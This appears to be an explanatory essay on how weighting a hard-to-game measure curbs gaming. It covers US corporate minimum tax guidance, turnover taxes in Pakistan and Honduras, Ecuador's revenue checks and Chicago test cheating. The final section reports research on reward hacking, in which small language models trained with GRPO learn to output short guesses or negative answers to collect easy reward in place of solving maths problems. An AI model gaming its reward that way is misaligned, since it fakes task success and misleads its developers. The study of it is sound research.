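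The tax figures are partly encouraging. Among US corporations with average pre-tax income of at least $1 billion, cash taxes rose from 18–20 percent of profit in 2020–2022 to about 22 percent in 2023 and 2024. But the number of companies that paid no cash tax or got money back stayed at 22 from 2022 to 2024. There is no comparison group, and companies in this period also had to spread their research deductions over several years, which could have raised their taxes even without the new law.

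### Treasury moves book income back toward taxable income

The law never taxed raw book income. According to Holland & Knight's *Treasury Department And IRS Provide Additional Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax Relief* (2026), it lists 14 adjustments and gives the Treasury broad power to make others that serve the tax's purposes. The Treasury proposed detailed regulations in 2024 and has since used that power repeatedly. IRS's *Additional Interim Guidance Regarding the Application of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (2026), better known as Notice 2026-7, describes the notices that came before it:

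| Notice | Main subject |
|---|---|
| 2025-27 | A simpler way to check whether the tax applies |
| 2025-28 | Income from partnerships |
| 2025-46 | Corporate transactions and companies in financial trouble |
| 2025-49 | Goodwill from older takeovers, repairs by regulated companies and other items |
| 2026-7 | Repairs by all companies, other intangible assets, past research costs and film production |

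Suppose a company spends $100 million on repairs and deducts it all from taxable income at once, but spreads the cost over ten years in its accounts. In the first year its book income falls by only $10 million, so the repairs add $90 million to the gap between the two measures. At 15 percent, that could cost a company paying the minimum tax $13.5 million that year. Under an adjustment in Notice 2026-7, the company ignores the $10 million and subtracts the full $100 million from adjusted book income, so the second measure now treats repairs the same way as the first.

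In the notation used for partial weights, let a be the share of the gap that comes from items the Treasury treats this way. The second measure becomes

Q − a(Q − P) = P + (1 − a)(Q − P).

If adjustments cover 40 percent of the gap between book and taxable income, the weight on book income falls from 1 to 0.6. With full weight on book income, a company with taxable income of $2 billion and book income of $5 billion has a minimum tax of $750 million. If $1.2 billion of the gap comes from items the Treasury has adjusted, the base falls to $3.8 billion and the minimum tax to $570 million. The company's regular tax at 21 percent is $420 million, so the extra payment falls from $330 million to $150 million.

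A uniform weight of 0.6 would produce the same bill, but it would reduce what a company on the minimum tax gains from any extra deduction. Under the adjustments, such a company saves the full 15 cents per dollar on listed deductions and nothing on others. Companies therefore have a reason to move spending into the listed categories and to ask for more categories.

Companies have asked for adjustments to book income, often successfully. Notice 2025-49 allowed one for repairs by certain regulated companies, and commenters then asked for one that covered all companies. The notice also allowed an adjustment for goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Tax law lets companies deduct goodwill over 15 years, but in their accounts they generally write it down only if it loses value. Companies argued that they couldn't have allowed for the new tax in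 takeovers they agreed before the law existed. After the Treasury accepted this, others pointed out that some other intangible assets had the same problem. Notice 2026-7 granted the requests on both repairs and these other assets. Hanlon and Shevlin had expected this kind of lobbying.

### Research deductions and a choice of methods

The most valuable change in Notice 2026-7 probably concerns research costs. In 2025 Congress let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and catch up on costs from earlier years that they hadn't yet deducted. Mondaq's *CAMT Guidance Catches Up To R&D Relief* (2026) explains that the catch-up deductions could reduce a company's regular tax so far that it owed the minimum tax and lost some of the benefit. The notice lets companies subtract these earlier costs from adjusted book income too.

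Meta (2026) recorded a tax benefit of $8.03 billion from the notice in its first-quarter results, after recording a charge of $15.93 billion when the 2025 law passed. The benefit made up 30 percent of the company's net income for the quarter, so a change in how the government taxes reported profit also raised reported profit. This shows how much a single company can gain from an adjustment, although the benefit isn't the same as $8 billion in cash for one year.

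Critics see little gain in subsidising research that companies have already done. CPA Practice Advisor's *Democrats Tee Off on Possible Treasury Corporate Tax Move* quotes the objection that the change "would have no impact on future investment decisions". Supporters can reply that Congress had just granted these deductions and that the minimum tax shouldn't cancel them.

The partnership notice has a different weakness. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Fact Sheet on Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax CRA Resolution*, from the committee's senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, a company can choose among six ways of counting its income from a partnership, and can use a different one for each partnership. Even if every method were accurate on average, the lowest of the six figures would tend to be too low. If each is typically off by $10 million and the errors are independent and follow a bell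 curve, the lowest figure will be about $12.7 million too low on average. Real methods share many of the same errors, so the bias would be smaller, but companies can still understate their income this way without falsifying anything.

The Joint Committee on Taxation put the cost of this notice at $10.3 billion, a little under 5 percent of what it had expected the tax to raise over ten years. Bloomberg Tax's *Senate Rejects Push to Nullify Corporate AMT Guidance* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 the Senate voted 47 to 51 against taking up Wyden's resolution to overturn the notice. In Accounting Today's *Senate blocks resolution to overturn CAMT guidance* (2026), the head of a budget watchdog accuses the administration of weakening the tax through "death by a thousand cuts" instead of asking Congress to repeal it.

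### From company accounts to the Treasury

Companies might prefer to lobby because lobbying can save tax without lowering the profit they report. Suppose m is 20 cents. If a company leaves a dollar out of its reported profit, it saves 15 cents in tax and loses 20 cents with investors. If it persuades the Treasury to leave the same dollar out of the tax base, it saves the 15 cents and can still report the dollar to investors. The strong outside incentives that protected book income in Richmond's data therefore make lobbying more attractive relative to underreporting profit.

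The tax also falls on few companies, which makes it easier for each to justify the expense of lobbying for a favourable notice. Richmond simulated a similar tax that Joe Biden proposed in 2020 and found that ten companies would pay $86 billion of the $337 billion it would raise over a decade. If companies responded as strongly as the early studies suggested, the total would fall by 18 percent, to $275 billion.

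The lobbying is well documented. Bloomberg Tax's *Companies Press Treasury to Ease Book-Income Tax More in 2026* (2025) reports that the Treasury had "whittled away" at the tax at the request of business. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) called the campaign for the research adjustment a "lobbying blitz". Her office opposed the campaign, but the Treasury's own notices also describe the requests it was responding to. It is less clear that pressure has shifted from accounts to rule-making. Showing that would require evidence that companies would otherwise have changed their accounts, and share prices from before the tax began and a small survey are not enough to establish this.

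Not every request for an adjustment is an attempt at gaming. When a company emerges from bankruptcy, its accounts may show a large profit because accountants have revalued its assets, and taxing that profit could harm a business that has barely survived. Separating repairs from other spending in old depreciation records also costs money and provides no useful information about tax avoidance. An adjustment that removes items like these can make the second measure a better defence against gaming of the first.

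People disagree about what the tax is for. Kevin Salinger, a Treasury official quoted by Mondaq, said it was "aimed at aggressive tax avoidance" and not at "routine business activity". On that view, the ordinary deductions that Congress grants should never have counted against a company. Shaviro would also take some legitimate items out of the gap. The Democrats who wrote to the Treasury in late 2025 thought the purpose was to make every billion-dollar company pay at least 15 percent of the income it reports to shareholders. If they are right, each adjustment for a deduction undermines that purpose a little more, even if the deduction is sensible.

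Moving the base toward taxable income also makes the second measure less independent of the first. If a shelter disguises ordinary spending as a deductible repair, unadjusted book income would still reveal it, because the accounts would spread the cost over several years. The adjusted measure takes the repair deduction from the tax return, so it can include the false deduction too. Auditors can still challenge the deduction, but the minimum tax no longer provides a second check.

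The rules are still changing. The IRS plans to propose further regulations based on the notices before it issues final ones. *AICPA wants changes in corporate AMT rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, asked for revisions to three of the notices. In late September, *AICPA Requests Modifications to Interim CAMT Guidance Application for Financially Troubled Companies* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported a further request. Researchers who repeat Richmond's test on the current tax will have to allow for the second measure's definition having changed while companies were responding to it.

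## Does total gaming fall? Business taxes and school tests

The evidence on US companies comes mostly from the gap between their two profit figures, which can't show whether managers replaced one kind of gaming with another. Researchers in Pakistan, Honduras and Ecuador had fuller records. They could see the sales and costs that firms declared, and in Honduras and Ecuador they could also compare declared sales with reports from customers, card companies and customs offices. In all three countries, the easily gamed measure, P, is profit, and the one that is harder to game, Q, is turnover (total sales before costs).

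### Taxing part of what firms spend

A firm can understate its profit by hiding sales or by inventing costs. Inventing costs is usually easier, because a sale has a buyer who may have reported it, whereas a firm can claim a consulting fee that appears in nobody else's records. Under a tax on turnover, costs don't affect the bill, so a firm gains nothing by inventing them.

Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, treat both taxes as special cases of a tax on

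turnover − µ × declared costs,

where µ is the fraction of its costs that a firm may deduct. At µ = 1 the firm pays tax on profit, and at µ = 0 it pays tax on turnover. The gap Q − P is simply the firm's declared costs, so a partial weight gives

P + w(Q − P) = turnover − costs + w × costs = turnover − (1 − w) × costs.

The deductible fraction µ is therefore 1 − w. A company with sales of 100 million rupees and costs of 98 million has a tax base of 2 million at w = 0, 51 million at w = 0.5 and 100 million at w = 1.

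A teacher's mark and an exam mark are on the same scale, but turnover can be 50 times as large as profit. A government that gives turnover more weight therefore has to cut the tax rate as well, or it will ruin its taxpayers. For most of the years that Best and colleagues studied, Pakistan taxed most companies at 35 percent of profit or 0.5 percent of turnover. The lower rate makes both kinds of lying less profitable. The middle row uses a mixed tax from their simulations:

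| Tax | Rupees saved by inventing 100 rupees of costs | Rupees saved by hiding 100 rupees of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent of profit (w = 0) | 35 | 35 |
| 0.9 percent of a mixed base (w = 0.48) | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 percent of turnover (w = 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

Hiding sales in Pakistan, unlike coaching for an exam, brings a business a much smaller gain when the second measure has all the weight than when it has none, because much less is at stake.

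Taxing turnover discourages some worthwhile sales. A trader who buys goods for 9,953 rupees and sells them for 10,000 makes 47 rupees. A profit tax takes only part of that. A turnover tax of 0.5 percent would take 50 rupees, which is more than the profit, so the trader doesn't make the deal. Under the mixed tax the bill is about 43 rupees, which leaves the trader a profit of about 4 rupees.

This is why the best fraction can lie between 0 and 1. A small move away from a pure profit tax prevents only deals that were barely worth making, and it immediately gives firms less reason to invent costs. If the government instead starts from a pure turnover tax, a small move away from it leads firms to invent only a few costs and allows deals with more worthwhile profits to go ahead. Best and colleagues prove that neither extreme is best if inventing the first rupee of costs involves almost no effort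 or risk for a firm. If inventing even that rupee is too risky to be worthwhile, firms report honestly and the pure profit tax is best.

### How declared profits reveal invented costs

Since 1991, companies in Pakistan have paid the larger of their profit tax and turnover tax bills, except in 2008, when the turnover tax lapsed. This isn't a mixed base, because the weight on turnover jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where the two bills are equal. At rates of 35 percent on profit and 0.5 percent on turnover, the bills are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover.

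Under a 35 percent tax on profit alone, a company with turnover of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 2 million might invent 1.5 million in costs, declare a profit of 500,000 and pay 175,000. Under the minimum tax it owes at least 500,000, which equals the profit tax on a declared profit of 1.43 million. Inventing costs to declare less than that saves nothing. Companies that would otherwise have declared less should therefore bunch at a declared profit of 1.43 percent of turnover.

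Tax returns show a sharp spike there. Best and colleagues estimated how many companies would have declared each profit rate without the minimum tax by fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution. The spike contained as many extra companies as the curve predicted for a range about one percentage point wide. So the companies that moved furthest declared a profit of 1.43 percent of turnover, when they would otherwise have declared about 0.5 percent. The difference is about 67 percent of the profit they declared, and Best and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to a fall in evasion.

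Several checks support them. The spike disappeared in 2008. When the turnover tax rate doubled to 1 percent in 2010, the spike moved to 2.86 percent, where the two bills were equal under the new rate. Newer, smaller companies that paid 20 percent on profit bunched at 2.5 percent, where their two bills were equal.

A real change in business can't plausibly explain the spike, because a tax of half a percent changes the return on a sale so little. To produce the spike without evasion, companies would have to change their output by 134 percent in response to a 1 percent change in what they keep from each sale. Companies also filled in about as many of the 42 cost lines on the tax return when the turnover tax applied as when it didn't, which suggests that those on the turnover tax weren't just neglecting to list all their costs.

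The size of the spike also reflects hidden sales. If a company stopped inventing a million rupees of costs but began to hide a million rupees of sales, its declared profit wouldn't change and it wouldn't join the spike. The estimate therefore measures the net fall in both kinds of evasion, which is much closer to deterrence than a fall in invented costs alone.

The 67 percent figure is the highest of three. The same method gives 17 percent for companies with the lower profit tax and 15 percent for 2010. The 67 percent figure is also fairly sensitive to how one fits the curve. In the journal version, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) give the fall in evasion as a maximum, "up to 60-70 percent" of corporate income. All three figures describe companies close to the spike and don't show whether owners moved business into unincorporated or unregistered firms, which file no corporate return.

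### What a middle weight would add

Since the real scheme switches between weights of 0 and 1, Best and colleagues had to simulate anything in between. They looked for the tax that would raise the most money while leaving companies' total after-tax profits unchanged. The answer depends on the elasticity of output, the percentage by which companies expand when they keep 1 percent more of each sale:

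| Elasticity of output | Best weight on turnover | Tax rate at that weight | Extra revenue at that weight | Extra revenue at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 percent | 76 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.5 percent | 76 percent | 73 percent |
| 5 | 0.11 | 3.7 percent | 75 percent | 70 percent |
| 10 | 0.06 | 6.7 percent | 75 percent | 66 percent |

A middle weight is always best, but at the lower elasticities it raises hardly more revenue than a plain turnover tax, which is simpler to run. The best weight also varies a lot with an elasticity that the data can't determine precisely.

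Even a weight of 0.06 has a large effect when turnover is so much larger than profit. For a company with a 2 percent profit margin, the costs it can't deduct would make up nearly three quarters of its tax base. This makes w hard to compare between rules unless P and Q are about the same size.

The simulation leaves out one drawback of taxing turnover. If a weaver sells cloth to a shirt-maker, the government taxes the cloth when the weaver sells it and again as part of the price of the shirt. This gives firms a reason to avoid buying from each other. In their theory, Best and colleagues find that this can lower the optimal weight on turnover, though changes in the price of cloth have the opposite effect.

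### When companies hide sales instead

Honduras introduced a similar tax in 2014 but exempted smaller companies, which gave some companies a strong reason to game the second measure. A company with declared revenue above 10 million lempiras (about $400,000) paid the larger of 25 percent of its profit and 1.5 percent of its revenue. The two amounts were equal at a profit margin of 6 percent. Lobel, Scot and Zúniga (2022) studied how firms responded in *Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses*, using corporate tax returns from 2011 to 2018.

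Companies well above the threshold behaved much as in Pakistan and bunched at a margin of 6 percent. The size of the spike from 2015 to 2017 implied that, under the profit tax, they had overstated their costs by 13 to 17 percent of their profits. The detailed returns suggest that companies overstated their spending on goods and materials. Just below the threshold, they claimed an average of 37 percent of revenue for these costs, and above it the share was almost 5 percentage points lower. Wages and interest payments, which are better documented, did not show a similar drop.

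Companies near the threshold could escape the new tax by declaring less revenue. A company with almost no profit owes 165,000 lempiras if it declares revenue of 11 million, but almost nothing if it declares just under 10 million. It saves about 16.5 centavos for each lempira of revenue it leaves out, whereas a company paying the minimum tax on revenue far above the threshold saves 1.5 centavos.

Companies clustered just below 10 million in declared revenue when the tax began, and the cluster disappeared in 2018, when the government raised the threshold to 300 million. Lobel and colleagues estimate that the most responsive companies would otherwise have declared about 11.8 million, which means these companies cut their declared revenue by about 15 percent.

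Some of these companies may really have sold less, but two patterns suggest hidden sales. The bulge was 65 percent larger among companies for which the tax authority had little independent information about sales. It was also about twice as large in retail, where few customers leave a record, as in manufacturing, where more customers are firms that report their purchases.

Below the threshold, these companies were once again taxed on profit (the first measure) instead of revenue (the second), so they could invent costs as well as hide sales. The exemption was part of the cause, because declaring a few lempiras more and crossing the threshold greatly increased a company's tax. The US minimum tax has the same weakness at its $1 billion threshold.

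However, companies can game turnover even without a threshold. Lobel and colleagues estimate that companies declare 0.35 to 1 percent less revenue when the share they keep after tax falls by 1 percent. If larger companies respond as strongly, a 1.5 percent tax would lower their declared revenue by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percent, because they would sell less, hide sales or both.

Nobody has weighed the revenue hidden by companies near the threshold against the fall in invented costs among larger ones, so the change in total gaming in Honduras is unknown. Lobel and colleagues did compare the minimum tax with a higher tax on large companies' profits. In their simulation, the minimum tax raised tax revenue by up to 30 percent and reduced companies' total profits by 10 percent. Raising the same amount from profits alone would have required an average tax rate of 40 percent and reduced total profits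 by 20 percent. Companies were already understating their profits, and the higher rate would have given them more to gain by doing so, so they would have spent more on evasion.

### A check on one line of the return

Ecuador's tax authority kept its profit tax and checked declared revenue more closely. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 emails to firms that had declared less revenue than other records showed, asking them to correct returns they had already filed. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) tracked the firms' responses in *Dodging the Taxman*. The sales had already taken place, so any change was purely in reporting.

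Most firms did nothing, and only 11 to 19 percent filed a corrected return, depending on the year. Some of the emails never arrived, and the authority could legally prosecute a firm for ignoring a request only if an official had delivered it by hand.

Firms that raised their declared revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the email gave the authority's own figure, and many matched that figure exactly. When the email gave no figure, they added only 36 cents. These firms then raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

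For example, the authority's sample letter describes a firm that declared revenue of $190,500 when other records showed $255,300, a discrepancy of $64,800. If it responded like the average firm, it would raise its declared revenue by about $60,300 and its declared costs by about $57,900, so its taxable profit would rise by about $2,400. Firms had to share 15 percent of profit with employees and pay a 25 percent tax on the rest, so the extra tax would be about $510.

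Some of the added costs may have been real. Tax officials in Ecuador look for suspiciously low profit rates when they choose firms to audit. A firm that wants to declare $10,000 of profit attracts less attention if it reports $20,000 of sales than if it reports $500,000. It may therefore hide real sales and the real costs that went with them. Carrillo and colleagues found some signs of this, since 5 percent of returns from firms that owed tax showed lower costs than other firms had reported on their behalf.

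Honest correction does not explain the whole pattern well, though. Of the firms that raised their declared revenue, 38 percent had originally declared none. The extra costs closely tracked the extra revenue, even when the amounts reached hundreds of thousands of dollars, and firms most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake. Whatever share was fake, declared profit hardly changed, so firms were understating it by almost as much as before.

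If every firm in the two later rounds had accepted the authority's revenue figure and changed nothing else, tax collection would have risen by $193 million. The firms that replied would have accounted for about $23 million of that. The emails brought in about $2 million. Most of the shortfall came from firms that ignored the request, but the firms that replied also reported new costs, which offset most of the $23 million.

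A check of this kind differs from a partial weight on turnover, even though both use the same figure. The check makes it harder to lie about revenue, but the tax is still on profit (w = 0), so an invented dollar of costs saves as much tax as before. A weight reduces the tax saved by each declared dollar of costs, whether or not an auditor can tell that it's false. If the firm in the letter made the same corrections under a weight of 0.5, its tax base would rise by about $31,000 instead of $2,400, and it would have less reason to invent the costs.

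The weight also halves the deduction for genuine costs, and it does nothing to uncover hidden sales, which were common in Ecuador. In 24 percent of returns, firms had declared less revenue than other records showed. A tax authority that wanted to rely on turnover would still need the emails, backed by a credible threat. As another remedy, Carrillo and colleagues suggest letting firms deduct only costs that are easy to verify. This is a form of conditional credit, since a cost reduces the tax only if it meets a test.

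### Test scores with and without stakes

Chicago's schools allow a comparison between a measure that carried consequences and one that mattered much less. In the 1996–97 school year the city put 71 elementary schools on academic probation. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, teachers in those schools were extremely worried about their jobs, and staff elsewhere badly wanted to avoid probation. Scores on the high-stakes test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, rose substantially in the second half of the 1990s, though changes in the city's population may have contributed.

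In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob looked at whether pupils had improved more generally and found no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. He attributes the rise on the Iowa test largely to skills specific to that test and to greater effort by pupils.

The difference between the two tests does not measure coaching alone, because it can also reflect how hard pupils try. A pupil who knows that a test matters may check her answers more carefully, which can raise her score without any learning or any trick by her teacher. If pupils took the state exam less seriously, their results could also understate their real progress.

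Jacob also found changes that would not show up in either set of scores. Teachers placed more pupils in special education, held some back a year pre-emptively, and spent less time on low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies. Some of those pupils may have needed the extra help or year, but such decisions can also raise a school's results without better teaching. If a class of 25 averages 50 points and the school excludes two pupils who would have scored 20 each, the average rises to 52.6. A pupil who repeats a year takes the next grade's test with an extra year of schooling.

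Some teachers cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes with unexpected jumps and falls in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. They estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as one would expect of gaming with a one-off cost.

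Chicago didn't give the state exam a partial weight, so these studies can't show what effect that would have had. They do suggest which problems it would and wouldn't have reduced. Weight on the state exam would have reduced the reward for drilling on the Iowa test's formats. But excluding a pupil in special education from both tests would have raised both averages, so schools would have had as much incentive to do it at w = 0.5 as at w = 0. They would have had more reason to teach science only if the second exam had covered it.

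### Audit questions inside the test

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher who studies educational testing, has proposed building the second measure into the test. Most questions would be of the usual kind, but a few audit items would cover the same material in ways that pupils wouldn't have met in test preparation. Pupils who have learned the material should improve on both kinds of question, while those who have mainly practised the usual formats should improve much more on the usual questions.

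Suppose that over three years, the share of ordinary questions a school's pupils answer correctly rises from 50 to 62 percent, while their score on comparable audit items rises from 40 to 45 percent. The audit items were harder from the start, so comparing the gains is more informative than comparing the levels. The 5-point gain on the audit items suggests that about 7 of the 12 points gained on the ordinary questions came from preparation that didn't carry over.

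This design avoids Chicago's problem with effort, because pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting and don't know which is which. It doesn't help with neglected subjects or with excluded pupils, who miss the audit items along with the rest of the test.

It also works better for schools than for individual pupils. With five audit items per pupil, luck alone can easily move one pupil's result by 20 percentage points. A school with 100 pupils has 500 answers, so its average has a typical error of a little over 2 points, or somewhat more because each pupil's answers are correlated.

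An education authority could use the audit items only to monitor score inflation, or it could give them extra weight in a school's score. Extra weight would reduce the gain from drilling on ordinary formats, but it would also encourage schools to find out what the audit items looked like. Teachers would soon add old ones to their practice sheets. The authority would have to keep writing unfamiliar questions and make each year's as hard as the last, which is difficult because the questions have to differ.

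### Adjusting a school's marks to its exam results

An exam can also correct teachers' marks for a whole class at once. The simplest method moves all the school marks in a class by the same amount, so that their average equals the class's average on the external exam. Suppose a teacher gives three pupils 90, 80 and 70, and the pupils average 60 on the exam. The adjustment takes 20 points off each mark, leaving 70, 60 and 50. If she had given everyone another five points, the adjustment would have taken off 25, and the final marks would have been the same.

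New South Wales, in Australia, uses a more elaborate version for its final-year courses. It also ties the top school mark in each group to the group's top exam mark. It then averages each pupil's adjusted school mark and exam mark with equal weight.

This looks like the Dutch half weight, but schools face different incentives. In the Netherlands, a school that marks everyone a point too generously raises its pupils' final marks by about half a point, before rounding, but with the adjustment it doesn't raise them at all. If it instead coaches the whole class to score one point higher on the exam, each pupil gains half a point from her own exam mark and another half from her adjusted school mark. The exam therefore has a weight of 1 in the class's average result, although the teacher's judgement still counts for half of how pupils compare with their classmates.

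A teacher can still favour one pupil, but only by leaving the others worse off. If she raises the weakest pupil's mark from 70 to 80 in a class of three, the class average rises by 3.3 points, and so does the deduction. After the deduction, the favoured pupil gains 6.7 points and the other two lose 3.3 points each. In a small class, the others may well notice and complain.

So the adjustment should stop schools from competing to mark generously, but also make coaching for the exam twice as valuable to a school as it is under a plain average. Whether total gaming falls depends on how easy it is to coach students for the exam.

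### Where total gaming fell and where it moved

The tax and Chicago cases sort as follows:

| Case | Gaming that fell | Gaming that rose or continued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, companies near the spike | Invented costs, net of any new hiding of sales | Possible moves out of the corporate tax | Fell on corporate returns |
| Honduras, companies well above the threshold | Invented costs | Probably some hidden sales | Fell on corporate returns |
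| Honduras, companies near the threshold | None shown | Hidden sales, with invented costs still worthwhile | Not measured |
| Ecuador, firms that corrected their revenue | Hidden sales | Declared costs, some of them probably invented | Mostly moved |
| Chicago schools | None shown | Test-specific preparation, selective placement, cheating | Not measured |

In Pakistan and Honduras, where total gaming fell, the change made each kind of lying less profitable. A company on Pakistan's turnover tax saved nothing by inventing costs and only half a rupee by hiding 100 rupees of sales. In Ecuador, inventing costs was as profitable as before, and firms did more of it. But Pakistan and Honduras lowered the tax rate and gave turnover full weight at the same point, so their results can't show how much a partial weight on turnover would achieve if the tax rate stayed the same.

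## The case for conditions instead of weights in AI training

AI researchers can change a weight and leave everything else as it was, which the tax reforms in Pakistan and Honduras did not do. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on small language models and concluded that no fixed weight is dependable. They argue that a model should get credit for an easy measure only when it has also satisfied a hard one.

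Their hard measure is correctness, which means the final answer to a maths problem matches the known answer. They combined it with one of two easy signals. The brevity signal rewards any answer under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which a developer might actually want. The negative-answer signal rewards any final answer below zero, as a faulty grading program might. The true answer is negative in only about 5 percent of the problems.

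In the notation used so far, the easy signal is P, correctness is Q, and w is the weight on correctness. The notation fits less well here than it does for school marks or company profits, because nobody would use brevity to measure correctness. The model is more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who can spend an hour on speed or on care.

### How group scoring cancels the weight

Li and colleagues mostly used GRPO, which scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below its group's average.

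Suppose a model writes 8 answers to a hard problem, and none is correct but 2 are short. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the two short answers earn 0.1 each and the other six earn nothing. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. Each answer's score is its distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, so each short answer scores 0.075/0.0433, or 1.73. With equal weights, the short answers earn 0.5 each, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.2165, so each short answer still scores 1.73.

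A weight of 0.001 on brevity would give the same result. When K answers in a group of n earn one amount and the rest earn nothing, each of the K scores √((n − K)/K), and the amount drops out. The weight starts to matter again when one of the 8 answers is correct:

| Group of 8 answers | Score of a short wrong answer, brevity weight 0.5 | Score of a short wrong answer, brevity weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
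| None correct, 2 short | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 correct but long, 2 short but wrong | 1.29 | −0.13 |

In the second group, the correct answer also scores 1.29 with equal weights, so training encourages it no more than the wrong ones. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the correct answer scores 2.62 and the short wrong answers fall slightly below average.

Groups without a correct answer were common at the start of these experiments. Before training, the smaller model solved 6.8 percent of the test problems on a single attempt. If all problems were equally hard for it, 57 percent of groups of 8 would contain no correct answer. Some problems were harder than others, so the true share was higher.

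The weight therefore has no effect where the task is hardest. The earlier derivation of a best weight also assumed that the trick takes more effort each time it is repeated, which is not the case here. The weight could likewise have no effect in a school that gave a prize to the best pupil in each class. If the exam were so hard that everyone scored zero, the teacher's mark would decide the prize at any exam weight below 1.

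The brevity weight cancels out because the method divides by the standard deviation, but some versions skip that step. In those versions, the short answers in the first group would score 0.375 with a brevity weight of 0.5 and 0.075 with a weight of 0.1.

### A theorem about treating signals equally

Li and colleagues also prove that treating the two signals equally favours the easier one. They imagine a model that can give a useless answer, make a short guess, or try to solve the problem. A guess always earns the brevity credit, and with probability η it is also correct. An attempt to solve the problem earns both credits with the same probability η. Otherwise it earns only the correctness credit with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

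The theorem assumes that η and ρ are both below 1. It also assumes that the reward stays the same if the two signals swap values, never falls when the model satisfies another signal, and is higher for satisfying one signal than none. Under these assumptions, the average GRPO update eventually leads the model to guess every time, whatever it did at first.

For example, if η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, attempts to solve the problem are correct 91 percent of the time and guesses only 10 percent. With equal weights, a guess still earns more on average, 0.55 compared with 0.505 for an attempt. The proof pairs up the possible outcomes. The two behaviours earn the same when an attempt succeeds, and the guess earns more when the attempt fails.

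In a simulation with these numbers, the model initially solves problems 45 percent of the time and guesses 5 percent of the time. Solving becomes more common at first, but guessing then overtakes it and reaches 99 percent after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem does not guarantee any particular speed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, guessing takes over only after a million updates, but their real training runs lasted 500 steps. The theorem also covers only two yes-or-no signals and replaces the randomness of real training with average updates.

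A model that always guesses isn't necessarily gaming, either. If a developer really valued correctness at 0.6 and brevity at 0.4, guessing would be the better behaviour whenever ρ was below two thirds.

For unequal weights, Li and colleagues have calculations but no theorem. The following figures convert their results into the weight on correctness above which the model learns to solve problems, for groups of 8 in which no answer can be both correct and short:

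| Chance that an attempt succeeds (ρ) | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, model starts out mostly solving | GRPO, model starts out mostly guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.83 | No weight up to 0.999 |

A fixed weight works well in this model if attempts usually succeed. But real training data mix easy and hard problems, and the same weight has to work for both.

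The first column of results suggests another remedy, which is to keep a heavy weight on correctness and drop the division. Li and colleagues tested dropping the division only with equal weights, so their experiments don't rule this out. It may have drawbacks. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried it on a task where a model had to call software tools in a set format. The model learned to make correct calls as well as it did with the division, but failed to learn the format reliably.

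### Training with fixed weights

Li and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 1.7 billion and 4 billion adjustable numbers. Each run used hard maths problems and lasted 500 steps. The results below are for 1,498 problems that the models had not trained on. They give pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct:

| Rule | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
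|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on the easy signal | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two signals | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Easy signal counts only if the answer is correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

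The results for negative answers show how unreliable a weight can be. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness, the 4B model did almost as well as with correctness alone, but the 1.7B model gave a negative answer 99.9 percent of the time and solved almost nothing. Testing the weight only on the larger model would have missed this failure.

Li and colleagues also tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers with the 1.7B model. In every run, the model ended up giving almost only negative answers, though a lower weight delayed this. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 when it was trained on correctness alone.

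When brevity was one of the two measures, the 0.9 weight failed for both models. Under equal weights, their answers shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, the 1.7B model answered 1. When trained on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4.

The 4B model's score for correctness alone is a better guide to what it could do than its score before training. The untrained score is lower than the 0.220 under equal weights, but that comparison is misleading because answers were limited to 512 tokens. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before giving a result.

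Another rule raised the weight on brevity while fewer than half the answers were short and lowered it when more than half were. Once short answers dominated, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The school with coaching materials would have stopped using them at that point, but both models still ended with nine-token guesses, scoring 0.140 and 0.222. Nearly every answer was a guess by the time the weight reached zero, which probably left few worked solutions for training to reinforce.

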